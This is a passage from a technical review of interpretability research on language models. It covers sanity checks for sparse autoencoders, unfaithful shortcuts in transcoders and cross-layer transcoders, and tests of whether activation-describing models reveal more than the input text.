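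This defence seems right, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But accepting it means accepting the main point, that an SAE can describe activations accurately and still reveal little about what the network has learned. The comparison between trained and random networks also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be sparse in the input.

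### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a different baseline, which keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. The paper first tests whether good reconstruction implies correct features. The researchers generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the same sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

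They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, together with three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, each latent's output direction is random and never changes. Only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions start out random and can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when each latent fires are random. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

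They measured interpretability much as Heap and colleagues did, but with GPT-4o-mini. For sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a sentiment or a programming language, and trained a linear classifier on it. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer about the country but not, say, the language people speak there. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents:

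| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics aren't enough to show that features are meaningful. They suspect that width alone inflates sparse probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents a few will fit almost any concept by chance.

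However, "match" overstates how well the baselines perform. The comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In one-sided tests across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because there were only three runs each.

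The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose u freely, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to be useful. They did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. Sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the learned part of the direction does not seem to explain most of the result.

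The learned encoder is a more serious complication. Both the interpretability test and sparse probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so readable latents are not very surprising in that case. The relevant baseline for these tests is the frozen encoder, which did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. This is still a lot for random encoder weights, and it gives a useful estimate of how much readability a researcher can get without training the encoder.

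The causal editing result is harder to dismiss because it involves the network's output. But the test uses a trained mask to choose which latents to swap, and some of the success may come from the mask. At the later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

### Latents that predict and latents that matter

Researchers usually choose latents whose activation correlates with a behaviour. They then remove or strengthen these latents to try to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether the scores used to choose latents predict the effect of these interventions.

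One example, chosen after the main analysis, comes from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A statistical measure of feature importance selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much as zeroing the top-ranked latent did.

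A latent can predict a model's output perfectly without affecting it. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal on ordinary text, (X, X), and the output is the second entry. A latent that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, and a regression of the output on that latent has a slope of 1, but changing the first entry alone has no effect. Ordinary text cannot reveal this, because the two entries differ only when someone intervenes. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which natural activations do not vary, observations alone are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

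The gradient supplies the missing information, since it measures how the output responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. Guo and colleagues estimate an intervention's effect as

α = average of (change in the activation) · (gradient of the output)

They show that the gap between this estimate and the one from regression has three parts. The latent may vary with other things that affect the output, as in the example with two equal entries. The output's average slope across different prompts may differ from its response to a small change within one prompt. The size of the change may also vary with the model's sensitivity, for instance if removing a latent changes the activation most on prompts where the output responds least.

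The comparison of the two estimates covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For the latents selected by the importance measure, the median effect estimated from the gradient was 2.8–4.6% of the regression slope. When single latents were removed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for regression.

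The second figure is below chance (50%) partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their regression used the latent's direction only at the last token, and in GPT-2 and the Gemma models about 30% of the selected latents had a noticeable effect but never fired at that token. Regression on an average over all tokens largely fixed this, but its predictions still had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate for 16–54% of latents, so the choice of token explains only part of the problem.

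Sets of latents chosen by gradient changed held-out outputs more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression in every combination of model and task. They also changed outputs more than sets chosen by the importance measure on three of the four models, but less on Gemma-2-2B. The gradient became unreliable for large interventions because it describes only small changes. At five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's estimate of the effect was off by more than half for most of the latents that the importance measure had selected.

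### Testing explanations against null models

Testing every latent in a wide dictionary for a relation to some behaviour can produce many false positives if the analysis doesn't correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3,700 of 73,728 latents would pass by chance even if none were related to the behaviour. Neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested very many locations without this correction and found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

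*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study and argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then report how uncertain the result is and check whether only one explanation fits the data. In the example with colours and shapes, both dictionaries fit, since each reconstructs every activation perfectly. In such cases, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or asking further questions that distinguish them, for example by intervening.

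The paper also proposes a test for whether a score is higher than an untrained network would produce. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies of the network are enough to reach p < 0.05. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers were clearly above the random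 baseline. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't have been enough, because the random networks did carry information about the labels.

A random network is the right comparison for testing whether training produced a structure, but it can't show whether the network uses that structure. For example, a latent for the token "Stark" appears in both trained and random networks, yet a trained language model certainly uses the identity of its tokens. Even a feature found only in the trained network may be unused. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several null models that test different claims, including partly trained networks, networks with only some layers randomised, and shuffled labels.

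The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them, and the case for SAEs is strongest there. Guo and colleagues likewise consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. Suppose a model keeps giving wrong answers to one type of question. An SAE can reduce a vast number of possible directions to a few dozen readable ones, and the researcher can then test each with gradients or interventions. If a latent turns out to be irrelevant, the researcher loses only the time spent testing it.

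A feature missing from the dictionary is a bigger problem, because no later test will reveal it. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the missing features were mostly the rare ones. If real SAEs have the same bias, a search that starts from the dictionary will tend to miss features that the network depends on only occasionally.

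## Can a replacement model get the right output by the wrong mechanism?

An SAE describes what one layer's activations contain. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next, and the MLP in between makes this hard to trace because the effect of one latent on another changes from input to input. A transcoder avoids the problem by taking the MLP's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as follows:

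z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input and z is the list of latents. A transcoder has the same design as a ReLU SAE, except that it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output instead of its own input. Each latent reads one direction and writes one direction, so a researcher can trace its effect on later latents through fixed weights, as long as attention and normalisation are held constant.

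A *replacement model* is a network whose MLPs have been swapped for transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use one to draw *attribution graphs*, which map how the active latents affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Before drawing a graph, they add the transcoders' errors back in as a correction, so the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The correction guarantees this agreement, so the agreement is not evidence about the mechanism. Without the correction, their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

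Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated how much the move from SAEs to transcoders changed. An SAE with readable latents and low error still describes the activations, though it may be awkward for studying computation. A transcoder with the same properties may reach the right output by steps that the layer never takes, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms. The transcoder must reproduce every layer's output in only one nonlinear step, which makes this less likely, but Olah's example shows that it can still happen.

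### A latent for one repeated input

The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the layer's own units, with one latent for the positive part of each entry and one for the negative part. Olah then made a single input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, …], account for about 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional latent, which contributes

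p · ReLU(k p·x − b)

to the output, where k and b are learned numbers. This latent detects p and writes p. The layer has no such unit, because it handles every entry separately.

The sparsity penalty favours this latent because p then needs one active latent instead of three, just as it favours one "red square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape. If each active latent adds λ to the loss and p makes up a fraction r of the data, the new latent lowers the average loss by 2λr. Training keeps it if this reduction outweighs the loss from the errors it causes on other inputs. Both repetition and a sparsity penalty are therefore necessary. The reduction depends on their product, which fits Olah's finding that this product controlled whether such latents formed.

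A hand-built transcoder illustrates the errors. Its inputs have three entries, none of them negative. The first latent is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the second and third have the same form for x₂ and x₃. A fourth latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes to all three outputs.

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Units active in the layer | Latents active in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
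| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.44, 0.12, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Each ordinary latent subtracts the other entries, which keeps it off for the repeated input. Olah's trained transcoder rotated its ordinary latents, with the same effect. This causes a large error when two entries are active together, but the average error stays low if that rarely happens in training.

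Language models memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for them, so a latent for one particular input isn't always a mistake. We can't tell from the latent alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the input, but finding the same latent with a randomised copy of the model would suggest it was the transcoder.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* is the table of these responses, where the entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j. In the hand-built example, the layer and the transcoder give identical outputs at the repeated input (1, 1, 1). Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 changes the layer's output to (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder's to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The layer's Jacobian therefore has ones on the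 diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones.

*Jacobian matching* adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example, the squared difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating it for a language model would take an enormous amount of computation, since a layer with 2,304 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with over five million entries for every token. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results, which requires only the response to a change in the direction v. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² equals the full squared difference. In the example, v = (1, 1, 1) gives 12 and v = (1, 1, −1) gives 4, and the average over all eight combinations of signs is 6.

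In Olah's toy model, Jacobian matching removed the latent for p, but the three ordinary latents remained slightly rotated. Olah presents this result as preliminary and identifies two limits.

A transcoder can game the comparison with latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. The latent ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 at x = 1, but its value there is only 0.01, so it adds little to an L1 penalty on latent values. Penalties that come closer to counting active latents penalize such latents more heavily.

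The other limit is that the true Jacobian may not be the right target. Many researchers think that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called *superposition*. If one active feature uses ten neurons, and those neurons also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones caused by interference from the others. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce this interference as if it were part of the mechanism.

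### How well do transcoders match real layers?

Transcoders for language models match the original MLPs' Jacobians rather poorly. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) compared the two on the same 18-layer model and found that the match got worse as transcoders grew larger. Part of the problem is that each active latent reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. With 50 active latents, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 50, while the MLP's can have a far higher rank. A transcoder can therefore be too expressive across the whole dataset, where it has room for millions of special cases, but not expressive enough on any single input.

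They see the same problem when models add numbers. Their transcoders broke addition into "lookup table" latents, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5, although other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. As an alternative, they built an explainer whose active parts are small linear maps, each covering many directions. Its Jacobian matched the layer's substantially better, and the match did not deteriorate in the same way with size, but the individual maps were harder to interpret.

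Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined which latents account for the match. In 13 public transcoders, they found many latents that were close copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies were a minority of each dictionary but typically made up about half or more of all latent activity in later layers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was the same using only the neuron copies, and only about 0.05 using all the other latents.

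Superposition and the small number of active latents might each explain part of this mismatch. But in the later layers, keeping only an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matched the Jacobian at least as well, so a better match was possible at the same sparsity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from these neurons and a trained linear correction. Compared with transcoders, these models reproduced each layer's output less accurately but came closer to the original model's final predictions. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. This seems plausible, but the comparison is probably biased in the neurons' favour, because the correction was trained directly on the model's predictions, while the standard transcoder loss covers only the layer's output. Training on predictions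 also helps transcoders. In a joint report by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used it to reduce the divergence between a GPT-2 replacement model and the original from 0.33 to 0.20.

A poor Jacobian score does not prove that a latent is spurious. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 responded, but none was specific to red. Some transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons were much more specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

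Nobody knows the correct list of features for a real model. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active ones fire. These neurons are readable, and each adds a known vector to the layer's output. The researchers then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time.

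| Explainer | Normalised reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder was clearly better on both measures, and it stayed ahead when the researchers changed its sparsity so that it no longer had the same form as the layer. Predicting a computation seems to reveal more about it than reconstructing its result. Yet the transcoder's average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, far from recovering the true vector, even though it could have copied the layer exactly and its error was only 1%. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so much of the shortfall may come from neurons that contribute little to the error.

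### Shortcuts across layers

An ordinary transcoder must at least follow the network one layer at a time. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) has more freedom, because its latents can write to the output of their own layer and of every later one. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m≤ℓ} W_dec^{m→ℓ} a_m

where a_m lists the latents that read the activation at layer m. They introduced this design because similar latents often appear in many successive layers. On a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

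The CLT graph is shorter and easier to read, but it may leave out steps the model takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful.

In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated the problem on a network whose mechanism the researchers had written by hand. The network receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. It takes two steps. The first layer computes

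e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT and a per-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active latents in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that a pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding contributions. The CLT therefore represents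 i as determined directly by the inputs, without using e, f, g or h, although the network needs them to compute i.

The training objective rewards this because a latent that is already active can write to another layer very cheaply. If the objective only limits the number of active latents, as TopK does, the extra output is free. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does take output size into account, through

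tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

but ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all the latent's output vectors joined together. Four output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, not 4. With c = a = 1, one latent that writes to four layers costs tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, while four separate latents cost 4 tanh(1) ≈ 3.05. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, so this may not be sufficient.

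Lookup tables grow quickly as problems get larger. If the task had n pairs instead of two, the two-step network would need 2n + 1 units, but a table with one latent for each true combination would need 2ⁿ latents. For 20 pairs, the network would need 41 units and the table more than a million latents. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impossible for many computations in language models. However, a CLT needs shortcuts only for combinations that are common in its training data, so it may still use them on frequently repeated text.

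Evidence from language models suggests that CLTs may take shortcuts. On GPT-2 Small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs it accumulated fairly evenly with depth. Shortcuts would produce both patterns, but so would legitimately merging features that persist across layers, which is what CLTs were built to do.

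A case study on Gemma-2-2B addresses the question more directly. It examined how the model predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The CLT graph suggested pure memorisation, with latents for particular tokens leading almost directly to "sell". The per-layer graph combined latents for words related to selling with general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These verb-list latents fired on 11 of 20 newly written verb lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

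This shows that the verb latents correspond to something that affects the output, and the researchers could find no counterpart in the CLT. It does not show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, or that the CLT's training objective caused the omission. One commenter objected that this CLT may simply have missed a feature, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might really use memorisation here.

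Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from two public CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its input direction resembled that of any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. But a latent that correctly merged computations from several layers would also look less like a single neuron, so this result doesn't show whether the merging was correct.

These problems don't necessarily lower a CLT's scores. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on all their metrics, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a smaller advantage on GPT-2. Being able to write across layers helps a CLT reproduce the model's outputs, whether or not it preserves the intermediate steps.

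### Would unfamiliar inputs expose the difference?

In an online discussion of the Boolean example, a commenter asked the researchers for inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. One researcher agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but did not accept this as a definition of faithfulness. Two networks could multiply correctly on every input but use different mechanisms, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

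The Boolean task gives some support to both sides. A simple shortcut of the kind the CLT learned has one latent for each true combination:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This formula agrees with the two-step network on the 16 training inputs and on every other input whose values lie between −1 and 1, so testing fractions in that range would not reveal a difference.

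| Test | Network's i | Shortcut's i′ |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = −1, with e then set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third test exposes the shortcut with an input outside the range, as the commenter expected, but such an input is easy to find only because both formulas are known. The last test uses an ordinary input and changes an intermediate value, e. The network's second layer takes e as input, so its answer changes, while the shortcut depends only on a, b, c and d and still predicts 0. Jacobian matching on the second layer could also detect the shortcut, because the slope of i with respect to e is 1 in the network whenever both pairs differ, and 0 in a CLT with no active second-layer latents.

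The disagreement therefore depends partly on what counts as unfamiliar. Researchers use circuits to predict what will happen when they remove a component or suppress a feature, and these changes put a network into states that no ordinary input produces. A replacement model that relies on a shortcut can match the network's output on every ordinary input and still mispredict the effect of such a change.

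## What does a language model add when it describes activations?

Most explainers produce scores, latents or graphs, which a researcher has to interpret. Some newer methods have a language model do the interpreting. This model, the *describer*, receives an activation from the model under study, the *target*, and describes it in English. A describer is far more expressive than a probe or a transcoder because it can apply dozens of layers, and everything it learned in training, to whatever it recovers from the activation.

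### From activation to text

LatentQA trains a describer on questions with known answers. As Barez and colleagues explain, a commercial language model first writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. Researchers run the target on the prompt, record its activations, and fine-tune the describer, often a copy of the target, to produce the answer from the activations and the question. An older method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a copy of the model without this training.

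Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a wider range of tasks. To ask an oracle about three activations from layer 18, they give it a prompt that contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question. The oracle's first two layers process this prompt normally. At each placeholder, the researchers then add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

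h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 200), then h′ = (3, 9). The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle generates its answer.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: LatentQA's questions, yes/no questions about matters such as sentiment or truth, and tasks in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the recorded activations. About 600,000 of the examples are prediction tasks, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026).

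Both methods need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The describer receives an activation h in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, without any question to answer. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ. For each activation, the describer writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those that give a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

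FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Before this training, both models were trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone. Claude was prompted to say what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The descriptions therefore read like reports of a model's thoughts from the start, so their tone isn't evidence that the target had those thoughts.

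### Right answers from the wrong source

Suppose a researcher inserts the target's activation from the sentence "She flew to Japan" into the describer and asks for the country's currency. If the describer recovers the word "Japan", it can answer "yen" using what it learned in training, whether or not the target computed anything about money. As in the two-bit example, but on a much larger scale, the describer computes the answer from inputs the target supplies.

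Researchers call the first step *text inversion*. It is a serious possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation encodes the whole prompt in principle, and learning to predict nearby tokens gives oracles extensive training in recovering text. The second step is easy for any capable language model. A correct answer therefore shows that the describer extracted information from the activation, but that information may be only the text, which the researcher already had.

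Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with the obvious baseline, a language model that receives the text and the question but no activations. They used six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, such as the currency of a country or the sport of an athlete. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. Patchscopes had an advantage, because it produced one answer for every layer of the describer and needed only one of them to be right. The target and the describer started from the same model:

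| Model | LatentQA describer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text on average, though the LatentQA describer did better on both kinds of question about athletes with Llama.

Li and colleagues also did the text inversion as a separate step. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama. Llama's scores on the six kinds of question also averaged 0.64. This shows that these questions can't distinguish a describer that reads the target's computation from one that reads the target's input, though it doesn't prove that the LatentQA describer worked by inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the same about their own evaluations. They expect a model with the full input to score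 highly on them, and they use the scores only to compare one NLA with another.

### Harder tests against the text

Questions about why a model did something should be harder to answer from the text. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3 32B, while reasoning about arithmetic, turned back or changed its approach for a reason that wasn't obvious from the preceding words. About 10% of the activation oracle's explanations were both correct and specific. Half of these explanations remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text.

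They then changed an earlier step in the reasoning, so that the model turned back for a different reason, and gave the oracle activations from the same tokens as before. In 15 cases from several subjects, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. The oracle had apparently picked up information from outside the tokens whose activations it received, but that information may have been only a nearby word.

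Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some poor results come from how researchers use the oracles. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation, but 2.10 when it received the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score with the full text. The Qwen oracles also tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so their answers don't show information that is present in the probabilities they give to "Yes" and "No". On one sycophancy test, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its probabilities ranked a sycophantic case above a normal one 83% of the time. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who used the same ranking measure in their own sycophancy test and got only 60%.

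Bauer and colleagues supply a better benchmark, AObench, whose tasks are meant to resist text inversion. Better training raised an oracle's chance-adjusted score on it from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain came from new training questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote by splitting a target's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. However, the oracle is a copy of the target, so if it recovers the text of the first part, it may be able to continue the reasoning itself and arrive at the same second part. A fair test would therefore compare the oracle with a copy of the target that receives the text and the same fine-tuning, because a less suitable model might fail where that copy would succeed.

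The same problem affects the best result for NLAs in this kind of test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text. They conclude that the model has knowledge it can't report when asked directly. This is plausible, since an author's age or period helps to predict the next word. But the NLA is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuning may have made it better at guessing these attributes from text it recovers from the activations. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so the text does contain evidence for these guesses.

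Jakkli and colleagues found a clear case in which fine-tuning changed which facts a model outputs. They asked an oracle what information a Qwen model was leaving out about topics censored in China, then repeated the questions without activations. On some prompts, the oracle's answers revealed more without the activations. Fine-tuning had partly undone the oracle's own censorship, so the facts in its answers could have come from its weights rather than the activations.

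Descriptions of activations do not clearly help predict what a model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted this no better than a baseline given only the transcript.

### Facts that only the target has learned

If neither the text nor the describer contains the answer, text inversion and shared knowledge can't explain why the describer answers correctly. Li and colleagues tried to create this situation with PersonaQA, a set of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and other attributes. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people, showed it prompts that contained a name but not the answer, and questioned a describer that had never seen the biographies.

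In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with each name. The LatentQA describer named the right country 72% of the time, while a text-only model got 36% by guessing from the name. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the describer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The describers' answers agreed better with the original stereotypes than with the shuffled facts, even though the activations came from a target that had learned the shuffled facts. When the people and attributes were entirely invented, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

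A describer can also score zero because it has to produce invented names it has never encountered, or because the target may not have had the answer in its activations when it read the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues raise the second possibility. In their own version of the shuffled test, the fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, which suggests that the targets' knowledge was fragile. Their activation oracles still did better than the earlier describers. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

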